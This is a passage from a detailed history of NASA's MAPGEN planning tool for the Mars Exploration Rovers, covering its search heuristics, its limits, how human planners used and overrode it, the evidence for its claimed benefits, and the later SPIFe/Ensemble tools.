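When a TAP adds a few requests at a time, the program can easily put them where they block later ones. The constraints on a request take effect only when the program tries to add it, so the network has no information about requests still in the hopper.

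The reference schedule partly made up for this. It came from solving an easier planning problem that included the daily constraints on requests not yet in the plan. Suppose that picture A must be taken within ten minutes before picture B, and that the light allows B only around noon. Even if the scientists left A's start time at 9:00, the reference schedule would put A close to noon. A TAP who added only A would then get it close to noon, and B would probably still fit when the TAP tried to add it an hour later.

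This also let the TAP sketch a plan in the hopper by giving requests rough times, then ask the program to complete it. But the reference schedule only influenced the search and reserved no time for B. Because the easier problem left out the flight rules, the schedule could also put a picture at a time when the rover couldn't take it.

#### A test of the two rules of thumb

Bresina, Khatib and McGann tested how much the priorities and the reference schedule contributed to plan quality. MAPGEN did not let them switch these features on and off, so they built a similar but simplified planner. Each test problem had 40 sampling activities to fit between 10:00 and 16:00, with random priorities, durations and preferred times. The 500 problems ranged from sols with room to spare to sols with far too many requests.

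One version of the planner added activities in random order. A second added them in order of priority, and a third also tried to keep them near an ideal reference schedule. Planning by priority took almost no extra computing time and got more of the important activities into the plan, an advantage that grew as the activities became longer and competed more for time. Staying near the reference schedule improved the timing of short activities, but the improvement shrank quickly as activities got longer. On average the third version took about 15 per cent more computing time than the second, though the difference varied greatly between problems.

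These results support using priorities on the rovers, where scientists routinely asked for too much. They give less support to using the reference schedule to satisfy preferences, since it helped least on the overfull problems that most resemble a rover's sol, probably because a crowded plan leaves few positions to choose from. The test did not cover the reference schedule's other purpose, keeping the plan recognisable after an edit. Bresina and colleagues report that users expected a small addition to cause small changes and disliked it when the whole plan shifted.

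The test also used a reference schedule that an optimising program had calculated in advance, whereas MAPGEN's reference schedule changed whenever the TAP moved something. The scoring applied the priority rule slightly less strictly than the scientists did. Each priority level counted ten times as much as the one below it, so eleven activities at the second-highest level would outscore one at the top.

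### What the speed cost

The first drawback was that MAPGEN's search was incomplete, so it could give up on an activity that would have fitted. A complete search finds a valid plan whenever one exists, or proves that there is none. Ai-Chang and colleagues wrote before the landing that the program avoided trying every option, "but at the cost of completeness". When MAPGEN returned an activity to the hopper, the TAP could not conclude that no place for it existed.

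The search itself may have lost few observations. Bresina and colleagues report that *plan everything* produced plans with close to the greatest possible number of observations, though they give no figures and do not explain how they determined the maximum. The decisions left over from earlier commands probably did more harm. Each new command started from the current plan, including the orderings the program had already chosen. This saved time because the program did not have to reconsider the whole sol, but those earlier choices could be bad ones for a later request.

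Bresina and Morris describe a case based on a real planning problem from the mission. The rover had to make two long measurements, one after the other, with different spectrometers on its arm. A flight rule prohibited switching on the second instrument during a communication pass with an orbiter, and the planner had decided to switch it on before the pass. The TAP then tried to add another reading, which took more than eight and a half hours and had to come before both of the others. The flight rule and the planner's earlier decision, made before anyone had asked for the extra reading, together left too little time for it.

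In such a case the TAP could remove some activities from the plan and add them again together with the new one, or reverse the order with a super-move. But the TAP first had to realise that the program's earlier choice was part of the problem. The timeline did not distinguish an order that a scientist needed from one that the program had picked, since both appeared as one bar after another.

A request could also fail without any negative cycle in the network. Suppose a plan has a 20-minute gap on either side of a communication pass, and the TAP wants to add a 30-minute activity. The gaps total 40 minutes, and the network is consistent until the program decides whether the activity comes before or after the pass. The program then tries each gap and fails, which produces two separate nogoods, neither of which explains the whole failure. Bresina and Morris point out that a richer kind of network,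 which can store either/or constraints, would treat the two as a single conflict. Checking that kind of network takes much more computation.

The second drawback was that MAPGEN still left energy to APGEN's simulation of one fixed schedule. A flexible plan stands for many schedules, which can use different amounts of energy. For example, if two half-hour observations both need the rover's computer, the computer is on for half an hour when they run at the same time and for an hour when one follows the other. The network may permit both arrangements, but it cannot represent the fact that the second uses more energy.

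A constrained move therefore guaranteed only that the plan still met its time limits. A TAP could drag an observation to another permitted time and end up with a plan that drained the battery too far. MAPGEN did not prevent this, so the TAP had to rerun APGEN's simulation and check the energy graph.

Before the landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues described a search that would repair plans that used too much of a resource by trying possible changes and keeping the ones that helped. This was difficult because each trial required a fresh simulation, and some repairs involved adding activities that free up a resource. The developers' 2005 account of MAPGEN's automatic commands lists only the three that add activities from the hopper. When a plan used too much energy, the TAP chose what to shorten, move or remove, and MAPGEN adjusted the timing of the remaining activities.

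## How human planners used MAPGEN on Spirit and Opportunity, from 2004

By the time a sol's requests reached the TAP, scientists and engineers had spent about two hours arguing over them. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith 2012), written by a NASA Ames researcher who was not on the MAPGEN team, describes the disagreements. Geologists, atmospheric scientists and biologists wanted the rover to go to different places and take different measurements. The instruments also suited different times of day, since visible-light pictures need good illumination and an infrared spectrometer needs cold and darkness.

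The scientists worked out their goals during the meeting. Smith explains that at first they had no clear idea of what the rover could achieve, or of how much they valued one goal over another. They proposed and examined options until they had primary and secondary goals for the TAP to turn into a detailed plan. Because the list was negotiated, a TAP who dropped or moved something to make the plan fit could upset an agreement the scientists had only just reached.

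### Building a plan a few observations at a time

The TAP began with the scientists' requests and the engineers' own activities in the hopper. According to Bresina and colleagues, TAPs found the Constraint Editor's display of conflicts useful while entering daily constraints, but once planning had started, only the developers used it, to find bugs in the program. Conflicts were probably easier to follow during constraint entry because the planner had not yet added its many orderings.

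The TAP then asked the program to add observations, usually with the command *plan selected goals*. A TAP might start with a drive and the pictures that had to follow it, look at the result, add a long spectrometer reading, and fill the gaps with atmospheric measurements. Because each command disturbed the existing plan as little as possible, the TAP could see what each addition changed.

The TAP could use *place selected goals* to schedule a single activity near a preferred time. A scientist could set a constraint that a spectrometer reading take place between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not record a preference for it to be as near noon as possible. A TAP who knew of the preference could ask the program to place the reading at the closest time to noon that worked.

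Planners could also get the same result by narrowing the permitted window, checking whether the plan still worked, and widening the window again if it did not. Bresina and colleagues considered this too slow and too crude for daily use. It also made a preference look like a requirement. Someone who later read "11:30 to 12:30" in the constraint list could not tell that the scientist would have accepted 14:00.

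### Why TAPs rarely planned everything at once

TAPs seldom used *plan everything*, even though it fit nearly as many observations as possible into the plan. Bresina and colleagues say this was because its plans tended to lack an intuitive structure, which made them hard to explain at the approval meeting, and because they were often worse by standards missing from the rover model and the priorities.

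Bresina and colleagues also say that using *plan selected goals* repeatedly led to a result similar to planning everything. If so, TAPs gave up little by working in steps, and much of what they gained was the knowledge of the plan that they needed to explain it at the meeting.

Working in steps also let the TAP act on some preferences that the program had no way to store. Early additions had the most room, so the TAP could favour an observation by adding it first. But early additions could block later ones, as happened with the three spectrometer readings.

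The developers say TAPs rarely used *plan everything* and often used *plan selected goals*, but they publish no counts and do not compare plans made in the two ways. Smith, who discussed rover planning with two of the developers, similarly describes TAPs selecting activities and placing them on timelines while MAPGEN filled in details and enforced constraints. He calls the approach "quite successful" but says it covered only a small part of the planning problem and did not use the full power of automated planning, which he and many other AI researchers would have liked to see.

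### Cutting the plan to fit the energy

According to Barrett and colleagues, who wrote as JPL operations staff rather than as the tool's developers, when APGEN's simulation showed that a plan used too much energy, the TAP usually deleted or shortened science activities until the graphs were acceptable. The TAP then moved other activities earlier to fill the gaps, changing the plan as little as possible.

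An activity that the TAP removed went back to the hopper with its details, so it was still available if somebody in the negotiation offered to give up something else or the simulation showed spare energy.

MAPGEN could drop low-priority requests on its own while adding activities, but Aghevli and colleagues say that people negotiated which goals stayed in a plan. The constraints were negotiable too. If two pictures an hour apart did not fit, the scientist might accept them 40 minutes apart, which could save both. MAPGEN could not propose this because it treated the hour as an absolute requirement, so the TAP or the scientist had to think of it.

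People at such a negotiation naturally want to know what would happen if they chose differently. Bresina and colleagues list questions that MAPGEN could not answer:

- What would have to come out of the plan, in order of priority, to allow more time for the arm's instruments or a longer drive?
- If a panorama does not fit as a whole, which parts of it do?
- What would have to be shortened or removed to make room for one more picture?

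A TAP had to answer these by trial, moving something to the hopper, adding the alternative, running the simulation and comparing the graphs. SpaceNews quotes Kanna Rajan, who led the MAPGEN project, as saying that the tool let a planner "iterate on that plan numerous times". Each trial took much less work than it would have by hand. But the reference schedule changed with every trial, so reversing the last few steps might not restore the original plan, and the TAP needed a saved copy to be sure of getting it back.

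Smith thinks that this kind of exploration came too late in the day. The scientists chose their goals before the TAP began planning, so they had finished their main discussion before the consequences appeared, though they had the strongest views about what to give up. He argues for using a planner during that discussion, when it could offer the scientists several clearly different plans and show what they would give up under each. But a planner needs some measure of what makes a plan good, and at that stage the scientists are still deciding that.

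### What the TAP could override

The ways of overruling MAPGEN differed in what they left in force:

| What the TAP did | What it changed | What still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an activity to the hopper | Removed it from the plan | All rules for the remaining activities |
| Dragged an activity (constrained move) | Its time | All constraints, including the program's choices of order |
| Dragged it with a super-move | Its time and the program's choices of order | Daily constraints and flight rules |
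| Changed or deleted a daily constraint | A timing requirement from the scientists | Flight rules |

In principle, the TAP could reverse any choice the program had made on its own. Deleting a daily constraint went further because it overrode a scientist's request, and Aghevli and colleagues describe such deletions as a matter for negotiation. The program would accept the deletion whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

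The TAP could not keep a plan that broke one of MAPGEN's timing rules, even for a few minutes. Because EUROPA could not reason about an inconsistent plan, MAPGEN repaired the plan after each edit.

The restriction made large rearrangements awkward. Suppose the scientists want to move a drive from the afternoon to the morning, and daily constraints tie four observations to it. A person might like to move the drive first, look at the energy graph and then deal with the observations one by one. In MAPGEN, the TAP might first have to loosen the constraints or send some of the observations to the hopper. Bresina and colleagues report that users sometimes wanted to work temporarily with plans that broke rules. The developers designed a way to switch constraints off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

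Smith says that MAPGEN flagged violated constraints when a TAP removed or reordered activities, whereas the developers say that the underlying plan was always consistent. Both may be right about different parts of the system, since EUROPA prevented timing violations, while APGEN's simulation allowed a plan to exceed a resource limit and reported it afterwards.

The TAP could not switch off a flight rule in MAPGEN, so formal waivers were handled separately. According to Barrett and colleagues, at least some waivers came much later in the day, after staff had combined and simulated all the command sequences. If the simulation showed a violation, the team either waived it or made a final edit. They warn that planning tools that don't allow for waivers may be much less useful.

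People could also add to the plan after it left MAPGEN. By 2009, staff loaded the finished schedule into a spreadsheet and annotated it by hand, because MAPGEN's model did not include everything the rover needed. Scripts then turned the annotated schedule into the master sequences. As the rovers aged and engineers found ways around their faults, the mission added new housekeeping commands to these annotations and scripts. This was flexible, but it meant that the rover would do some things MAPGEN had not checked.

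### Signing off and defending the plan

Trust in MAPGEN mattered because the TAP had to sign off on the plan as valid and then defend it to scientists and mission specialists. The TAP could rely on the program to check that no activity broke a timing rule in its model, but this check did not show whether the plan was good or included the right observations.

Smith says scientists need to be able to ask questions about a plan, such as why one activity comes before another, why a particular goal is missing, or what would happen if an activity waited until four in the afternoon. The answer to the first question depends on whether a scientist asked for that order, a flight rule required it, or the program picked one of two acceptable orders. In the last case the TAP could offer to change the order, but the timeline alone did not show which case applied.

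Questions about missing observations were riskier to answer. Because MAPGEN's search was incomplete, its failure to place an observation did not prove that the observation couldn't fit, so a TAP who told a scientist there was no room could be wrong. Trying the observation in a few places by hand first would make that answer considerably safer.

In the 2009 process, people met to approve the master schedule, its validity reports and the rover's planned movements, met again to approve the command sequences, and inspected the combined sequences before transmission. *My first day roving on Mars*, a first-person account of a planning shift on Opportunity, describes the last walk-through, when people around the room called "check!" as they confirmed their own parts. The newcomer helped to catch typing errors, spot constraint violations and suggest alternatives. The account does not name MAPGEN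 and comes from years after the landing, when Opportunity was near Endeavour Crater, but it shows that people still looked for violations by eye after years of working with automated checks.

Barrett and colleagues see every step of this intensely manual work as a chance to make an error, but also to notice one or adapt to something unexpected, such as a dust storm. Others would examine the TAP's plan again, but they might find a mistake only hours later, when it was harder to correct.

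### Late changes

When a late request came in, the TAP could easily shorten an observation or move it earlier, because the constraints shifted the other activities to match. Moving an observation to another sol was difficult, because it broke the constraints that held each group of activities together. Barrett and colleagues say that, because of this difficulty and the lack of time, people rarely requested such changes.

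That last observation may mean that the early planning was good enough that nobody needed large changes, or that scientists learned which requests would hold everybody up and stopped making them. Both probably happened, and they are hard to separate from the outside. If scientists did hold back requests, a record of the changes they asked for would understate the changes they wanted.

The chain of tools made late changes even harder. Aghevli and colleagues explain that the mission had joined programs from different teams, and that plans usually passed from one to the next through one-way translations. Scientists defined activities in one program, somebody added constraints in another, and the TAP planned in MAPGEN. Once a plan had moved on, the team could not easily make changes that required an earlier program. For example, if a scientist wanted a different constraint at the approval meeting,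 the change had to be made two steps back.

Aghevli and colleagues drew partly on a field study in which specialists in human-computer interaction at NASA Ames watched the rover operations for 90 days to learn how people and software together produced each day's plan. The specialists studied the whole process rather than MAPGEN alone, so their evidence is broader than the developers' own reports. They were not outsiders, though, since they worked at the same research centre as the developers and went on to help design the tools for later missions. The needs the paper lists include carrying out negotiated changes efficiently and explaining the result to colleagues, which matches what the MAPGEN team reported about the approval meeting.

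Zara Mirmalek's book *Making Time on Mars*, as summarized by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society (2020), describes work spread across three sites on two planets and governed by two Martian time zones. As the team tried to keep to Mars time, technology and communication broke down, and people used informal workarounds and did extra work to support the technology itself. These problems are not specific to MAPGEN, but they are a reason to be careful with official descriptions of the planning day, in which each tool receives its input on time and passes on its output.

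### Planning after Mars time

Mishkin and Laubach (2006) write in *From Prime to Extended Mission* that the mission never intended to keep up its original pace indefinitely, and that the process began to change before the first three months were over. In *Working the Martian night shift*, Mishkin, Limonadi and colleagues (2006) describe how operations designed for less than four months developed into something the mission could continue without an end date. In the summer of 2004, the scientists returned to their own institutions and took part from there (Joswig and Shams, 2011). After that, a TAP often had to defend plans to people who were not in the room.

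The mission also moved to weekday shifts on Earth time, so a single shift sometimes had to plan more than one sol. In a typical week that Barrett and colleagues describe, Opportunity's team planned every weekday and Spirit's planned on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The Friday shift planned three sols to cover the weekend. A rover could drive and move its arm only once per shift, because the team had to see the outcome before planning the next movement. Spirit could therefore drive on at most three of the week's seven sols, and Opportunity on at most five. On the remaining sols, they could still use their other instruments.

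This gave the team more sols to plan in each shift and less time. By 2009 it had to produce command sequences within ten hours, so it moved much of the early planning from MAPGEN to a spreadsheet. The day before a shift, staff made a skeleton plan for each sol. They copied in the communication passes, the direction the rover would face and the predicted solar energy, then adjusted the length of blocks such as "Remote Sensing" until the sol's energy balance was acceptable. This often took less than 15 minutes per sol.

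Scientists saw the skeleton plans at the start of the shift and could ask for changes. If an observation did not fit any block, somebody altered the spreadsheet and accepted the change if there was enough energy. This was close to the early exploration that Smith later recommended, but the mission did it without an automated planner. At that stage people only needed to know when the rover would be awake and how much power it would use. Barrett and colleagues say that the full activity planner added unnecessary work, and they conclude that a tool's interface should be as simple as the task allows.

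MAPGEN's job changed as a result. Staff usually constrained the science activities to run one after another within the agreed blocks, and software entered nearly all of these constraints. MAPGEN then broke the activities into their parts, worked out when the computer had to be on and added the heating. The planner checked the engineering activities for wrong settings and made small adjustments for energy. Constraint entry and activity planning together took about half an hour, and Barrett and colleagues describe the MAPGEN step as mostly inspection.

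MAPGEN's search could choose among thousands of orderings, but it had little left to do once people had settled the order. The team still needed the program to supply the details and enforce the rules. The work had at first taken up to four hours per sol, and the time saved later came more from the spreadsheet and the team's experience than from automated planning. Barrett and colleagues say the improvement became possible only after months of operations had shown which features most plans shared and how those features fitted around the communication passes.

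### How many plans, and for how long

Aghevli and colleagues report an output of nearly two thousand plans by 2006, after more than two years of work on both rovers, but do not define a plan. Two and a half years is about 890 sols, or roughly 1,780 for the two rovers together, which roughly matches the figure if they counted one plan per rover per sol. The figure cannot be a count of planning shifts, because by then one shift often covered several sols. It also does not show how many of the plans depended heavily on the automatic commands.

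MAPGEN was still in daily use when Bresina and Morris (2007) published *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, and Barrett and colleagues described it as part of the current process in 2009. Smith wrote about it in the past tense in 2012, though he was mainly discussing the first year of operations. It is unclear when the mission stopped using it. Spirit last communicated in March 2010, and Opportunity continued until June 2018.

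## What the teams reported about MAPGEN's gains and faults, 2004–2007

Early in the mission, according to SpaceNews, Kanna Rajan and MAPGEN's other developers said that mission personnel thought the program had increased the rovers' scientific output by 20 to 40 per cent. The baseline was the manual approach used for Mars Pathfinder, which landed NASA's first Mars rover in 1997. The developers also published a list of the program's faults, for which there is much better evidence than for the gain.

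### Testing the 20–40 per cent estimate

Rajan's team reported the figure second-hand, without identifying the people who made the estimate or explaining how they arrived at it. Bob Kanefsky, whom SpaceNews quotes as an Ames engineer on the mission's staff, also belonged to the MAPGEN team, so some of the people judging the tool may have helped to build it.

The estimates were subjective, and it isn't clear what the estimators counted. An increase in "science" could mean more observations, more hours of instrument use, more data or more valuable results. These can conflict. For example, replacing an eight-hour spectrometer reading with a dozen pictures increases the number of observations but makes the sol less valuable if the scientists cared most about the reading.

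Pathfinder was also a poor baseline. Its rover, Sojourner, weighed about 10 kilograms, less than a fifteenth as much as Spirit or Opportunity, and stayed close to the lander that relayed its signals. It carried cameras and one spectrometer but had nothing comparable to the later rovers' arm-mounted tools. The teams also differed. Spirit would have returned more than Sojourner however people planned its sols, so the estimators had to imagine what a team using Pathfinder's methods would have achieved with Spirit.

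Both rovers used MAPGEN from the start, so neither could serve as a control. The mission could still have run a fair test on the ground by giving two equally experienced TAPs the same sol's requests, one using MAPGEN and the other APGEN alone, and comparing their plans at the deadline. The material existed, since Aghevli and colleagues later ran a newer planner on archived plans from the rovers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

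There doesn't seem to be an independent or later figure either. In *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations*, Chien, Johnston and colleagues (2012) list automated planning systems used in space and give measured benefits for many of them. Scheduling software increased the use of the Hubble Space Telescope's observing time by over 30 per cent, and a planner for Orbital Express, a satellite-servicing mission, reduced planning errors by 35 per cent. For MAPGEN, they report only that the rover mission uses it. Their co-author Jeremy Frank led the planning group at NASA Ames and had written about EUROPA with Ari Jónsson, so he would probably have known of a good figure.

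Many of the survey's figures also come from people who built the systems, but some of them had an easier comparison to make. The Earth Observing One satellite was already in orbit when a new version of its planning software raised its weekly observations by 30 per cent, so its team could compare the same satellite before and after the change. Spirit and Opportunity had no period without MAPGEN to use as a baseline.

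MAPGEN probably still produced some gain, because a TAP who had to repair every timing conflict by hand would have had less time to try alternatives and would probably have left gaps in the plan. The program could help less on sols when energy was the main limit, though it could sometimes save energy by letting activities share the computer's time. The mission's staff were well placed to notice that MAPGEN helped, but they could not tell whether the gain was 10, 20 or 40 per cent.

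### Why an activity would not fit

Bresina and colleagues describe the need for better explanations as the clearest lesson from their observations. A TAP could see that the program would not insert an activity, or that a bar on the timeline would move no further, but often could not see why. The developers think explanations would have made TAPs more effective and helped greatly in training. The developers could not always fix the problems they saw during the mission, because some were too complex and the mission restricted changes to software already in use.

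MAPGEN's nogoods (sets of conflicting constraints) contained the reason, but once planning had begun they could contain hundreds of constraints, too many for a Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) to use.

The nogoods were long partly because of how TAPs built plans. When a TAP added an observation, the program began to enforce constraints it had not used when it chose the order of earlier activities, so the new constraints often contradicted those choices. Many of the choices concerned small activities inside larger ones, such as a heater warming up within an observation. If an observation's duration contributed to a conflict, the nogood also had to include every part that determined that duration.

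In an invented example of the problem, a plan contains a 15-minute picture and a one-hour drive that must end by 13:30. The rover cannot do both at once, and the planner has put the picture first. The TAP now tries to add a spectrometer reading that cannot begin before 10:00, and the picture must start at least ten minutes after the reading ends. The reading takes 140 minutes, with 25 for heating, 5 for positioning the arm, 105 for measuring and 5 for stowing the arm. It can end no earlier than 12:20, so the picture can end no earlier than 12:45, but the drive has to start by 12:30.

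Bresina and colleagues proposed two steps for compressing a nogood:

1. Replace the parts of an activity with its total duration, if the parts matter only because they determine that duration. In the example, four pieces of the reading become "the reading takes 140 minutes".
2. Join these durations to the daily constraints that link them. The reading, the wait and the picture become "at least 165 minutes from the start of the reading to the end of the picture".

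The second step relies on the TAP already knowing the durations and daily constraints, and separates these from the planner's own choices, which the TAP may never have noticed. Here the planner had put the picture before the drive. Reversing that order solves the problem, because the reading can then run from 10:00 to 12:20 and the drive from 12:20 to 13:20, with the picture afterwards.

Based on examples from the mission, the developers say that the two steps typically shorten a nogood by a factor of ten. A conflict with 300 constraints would still leave about 30 items, which is a lot to read under a deadline. The developers therefore considered a third step, which would replace a long series of the planner's choices with a single statement of where the planner had put the first and last activities in the series. Such a series can run through unrelated parts of the plan, and the details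 in the middle are of little use to the TAP. Because a summary can be baffling, the developers also wanted the TAP to be able to expand any line.

The developers had worked only on conflicts that arise before the program tries any position for the new activity. If the program tries several positions and each fails for a different reason, the explanation has to combine those reasons. A network can also contain several conflicts. The developers hoped to show the TAP the conflict easiest to understand and fix, or to find a constraint that several conflicts shared so that one change would remove them all. Both ideas require a list of the conflicts, and the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

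The work on compressing explanations was still research in 2005, and Bresina and colleagues report no trial of the compressed explanations with TAPs. The tenfold reduction is in length, and a short explanation can still leave a TAP unsure what to change.

### Requirements without preferences

Scientists could tell MAPGEN what an observation required but not what would make it better. Bresina and colleagues give the example of three pictures of the atmosphere that must be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart. The scientist would like them as far apart as possible but cannot enter this preference in the program. Pictures at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00 satisfy the constraint, and so do pictures at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. MAPGEN had no basis for choosing the second set, which covers six hours of change in the atmosphere instead of one.

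The reference schedule could include a preferred start time for an activity, but not a preference about the time between two activities. A TAP could adjust the minimum gap by trial and error, but had to start again whenever something else in the plan changed.

To fix this, the developers extended the Constraint Editor so that scientists could enter preferences about an activity's start, its end, or its distance from another activity. The program then needed a rule for choosing between schedules that satisfied different preferences. Suppose that one schedule satisfies three preferences with scores of 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another scores 6, 6 and 5. The developers had methods for four rules:

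- The *utilitarian* rule adds the scores, so it prefers the first schedule by 20 to 17.
- The *weakest link* rule compares the lowest scores, so it prefers the second by 5 to 2.
- The *Pareto* rule rejects a schedule only if another is at least as good on every preference and better on one. It accepts both.
- The *stratified egalitarian* rule allows well-satisfied preferences to lose something if this helps a badly satisfied one, provided the losers stay at or above a level that the other had not reached. It prefers the second schedule.

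If the three preferences belong to three different scientists, the rule determines whose observation suffers. The scientists settled such questions by negotiation, and a program that applied one rule every sol would have decided some of them in advance. The developers wanted only to use the preferences to choose which version of a flexible plan to display, or to calculate a better reference schedule before planning began. Their later simulation suggests that a better reference schedule would have helped least on crowded sols.

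Preferences about the whole plan were also difficult to handle. For instance, a flight rule might set a minimum battery charge, while engineers would prefer the battery to end the sol well above it. Treating the preferred level as a strict limit would exclude safe plans, and ignoring it would leave the engineers to correct the plan by hand.

### Working with an unfinished or partly frozen plan

Users sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged a plan. MAPGEN did not allow this because EUROPA could not calculate permitted times for an inconsistent plan, and MAPGEN needed those times to limit constrained moves.

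Bresina and colleagues saw two ways to relax the restriction. The program could isolate the inconsistent part of the plan and keep reasoning about the rest, or it could let users switch constraints off and on, a feature they had designed but never built. In 2006, Aghevli and colleagues, who included Bresina and other members of the MAPGEN team, put the need more strongly, listing the ability to work with inconsistent plans as something users must have.

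TAPs also wanted to limit what the program could change. A TAP might have an agreed plan for the morning and want to work only on the afternoon. Pinning could hold one activity in place, but users wanted to protect a whole stretch of the sol or a chosen group of activities. Without this, adding an activity at 15:00 could move one already agreed on for 10:00 if a chain of constraints connected them.

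To help with the trade-off questions that MAPGEN could not answer, the developers were working with Karen Myers and Michael Wolverton of SRI, a research institute in California, on planners that accept general advice from users. They also wanted to show users several plans that differed in important ways.

### Why energy repairs mostly failed

The developers had little success with automatic repair of plans that used too much of a resource. The program had to search for changes that saved enough of it, and each attempt needed a new run of APGEN's simulation.

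Shared equipment makes this search harder. Suppose a plan uses 25 watt-hours too many and includes two simultaneous half-hour observations. Each instrument uses 5 watt-hours, and the computer uses 20 while it is on for both. Removing either observation saves only 5 watt-hours because the other still needs the computer, while removing both saves 30. A program that tries one change at a time may never test removing both, because each removal saves so little on its own.

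A plan with 40 activities contains 780 pairs, so testing the removal of every pair would take more than an hour if each simulation took five seconds. The program would also have to consider larger groups, as well as shortening or moving activities. A TAP who knew that the two observations shared the computer could go straight to the right pair and ask the scientists whether they would accept the loss.

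### What ninety days of observation revealed

The Ames specialists in human-computer interaction, who watched rover operations for 90 days, reported problems between the tools as well as inside MAPGEN.

Late changes were hard to make because plans mostly passed in one direction through a chain of separate programs. Each program also had its own screens and data formats. According to Aghevli and colleagues, the tools often offered different ways of doing the same small job, so users had to learn several.

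Integrating the tools had also been difficult during development. Teams wrote them separately and connected them late, and because the connections were scripts that passed files, a faulty connection was not always obvious.

Ingham (2006), in *Goal-based Operations*, described the same arrangement as a "product flow", in which people measure progress by how far a plan has moved along the chain of tools. He said that going back to an earlier tool is awkward, so people usually fix problems in whichever tool they have reached, and the earlier tools no longer hold the current plan. For example, if somebody lengthens an observation after the plan has left MAPGEN, MAPGEN cannot check whether the next observation still starts 30 minutes later. Ingham was arguing for a different kind of operations software, so he had a reason to stress the drawbacks, but he worked at JPL, which ran the rovers, and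 his account agrees with the Ames study.

The tools also used separate descriptions of the rover. Mission staff kept an Activity Dictionary, a document defining everything the rover could do, while a planning expert wrote EUROPA's model by hand. Aghevli and colleagues report that the model was efficient but often inconsistent with the dictionary and with the models in other tools. If engineers increased a heating time from 25 to 30 minutes and nobody updated the model, MAPGEN could accept a plan that allowed five minutes too few for heating. A later check might catch the error, but by then the TAP's shift could be over. Ingham saw the same risk in the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, whose planner and fault-diagnosis program used different descriptions of the spacecraft.

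Activities in MAPGEN seemed to move without a reason, which Aghevli and colleagues say can be very disconcerting for a user even when the movement corrects a violation. The developers had made the program keep changes small so that its help would feel natural and unobtrusive, but even a small change can be puzzling. A TAP who drags a picture by 20 minutes may see a spectrometer reading several hours away move too. The two are connected through a heater, the computer and an order that the planner chose earlier, but the timeline shows only the resulting move.

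This has the same cause as the unreadable nogoods. The program could identify the constraints that linked the picture to the reading but had no short way to show them to the TAP. Moving activities less would have reduced the surprises without explaining the ones that remained. The later tools for Phoenix and Curiosity left violations in place and moved activities to repair them only when the user asked.

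The study's links with the developers went beyond a shared research centre. Michael McCurdy and Alonso Vera, who co-wrote the 2006 paper on the successor tools, also co-wrote the MAPGEN paper by Ai-Chang and colleagues. By 2006, the group was presenting a replacement, which gave it a reason to dwell on the old tools' faults. Aghevli and colleagues called their paper "a somewhat rough account" of a personal view, and they do not report how often activities moved unexpectedly or how much time the one-way transfers took. Their evidence is enough to show that these problems existed, but not to rank them.

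### Which services mattered most

The developers concluded that un-planning, constraint enforcement and scheduling the rover's processor were worth at least as much to users as goal-driven planning, in which a program works out a plan to make the requested observations.

TAPs relied on un-planning, or returning an activity to the hopper, to cut an overfull plan. Removing a picture by hand also meant finding and removing the heating and computer time that served only that picture, while keeping whatever other activities still needed. MAPGEN kept track of which supporting activities belonged to each activity.

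Constraint enforcement spared the TAP from checking a hundred or more daily constraints after each edit. It worked the same way whether the program or the TAP had chosen an activity's position, so it could help even a TAP who distrusted the automatic search.

Processor scheduling meant deciding when the rover's computer should be on, which could change whenever an activity moved. MAPGEN recalculated the computer's on and off times itself. The scientists had no reason to argue over these times, so the TAP lost little by leaving them to the program.

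Later practice on the mission supports the developers' ranking. By 2009, in the process Barrett and colleagues describe, the search had little left to do, but staff still relied on MAPGEN to plan the heating and when the computer would be awake.

The estimate of 20 to 40 per cent covered MAPGEN as a whole, and nobody separated the contribution of the search from that of the routine services. If the developers were right about what users valued, much of any gain came from MAPGEN keeping track of heaters, computer time and constraints while a person decided what the rover should do. Bresina and Morris reported in 2007 that the lessons from MAPGEN had already influenced the design of the planning system for the next rover, Curiosity.

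## The planner as adviser: tools for Phoenix and Curiosity, from 2006

After watching rover operations for 90 days, the human-computer interaction specialists at NASA Ames built a prototype planning tool to show how the bottlenecks they had seen could be removed, and to get users' reactions before anybody wrote the real software. Aghevli and colleagues describe this as fitting the technology to the process, whereas earlier missions had often fitted the process to their existing software. The specialists then stayed on as equal partners. They met mission staff, programmers and planning experts every week to choose features, and tested the designs with the scientists and engineers who would use them.

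The work led to Ensemble, a toolkit shared by Ames and JPL that each mission could use to build its own planning application. People laid out and edited plans in its SPIFe component, the Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration, while EUROPA 2, the next version of MAPGEN's planner, reasoned about time. *Mission operations planning* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) reports that by 2006 NASA had chosen Ensemble for two future missions, the Phoenix lander and the Curiosity rover.

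Aghevli and colleagues wanted the new tools to have "a far more mixed-initiative flavor" than MAPGEN. In practice, this gave people more control, because the planner would now change a plan only when someone asked it to.

### The same edit in MAPGEN and in SPIFe

Suppose a plan contains two pictures of the atmosphere. The first must start between 10:00 and 10:15, and the second must start 30 to 60 minutes after the first. They are scheduled for 10:00 and 10:45, and the planner on duty wants to move the second to 11:30.

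In MAPGEN, the TAP drags the second picture to the right and it stops at 11:15, the latest time the constraints permit. When the TAP lets go, the first picture moves to 10:15 to keep the gap within an hour. The plan is valid, but the second picture is not where the TAP wanted it.

When the user moves the second picture to 11:30 in SPIFe, the first stays at 10:00. The gap is now 90 minutes, half an hour longer than allowed. SPIFe lists the violation, tries to explain its cause and marks the activities responsible on the timeline. The user can ignore it and carry on rearranging the sol, or ask the scientist whether a 90-minute gap is acceptable.

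The user can also select "Fix Violations" to have EUROPA 2 try to repair every violation in the plan. In this example, it might move the pictures to 10:15 and 11:15, where MAPGEN would have put them. SPIFe highlights each activity that moved and shows the change, and the user can undo the repair. The undo matters because EUROPA 2 may take an activity out of the schedule if it cannot repair a violation any other way, so a single command could remove a scientist's observation.

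SPIFe kept MAPGEN's constrained move as an aid for users who wanted linked activities to move together. EUROPA 2 could suggest adding an activity or constraint, but it did not itself add the kinds that users added.

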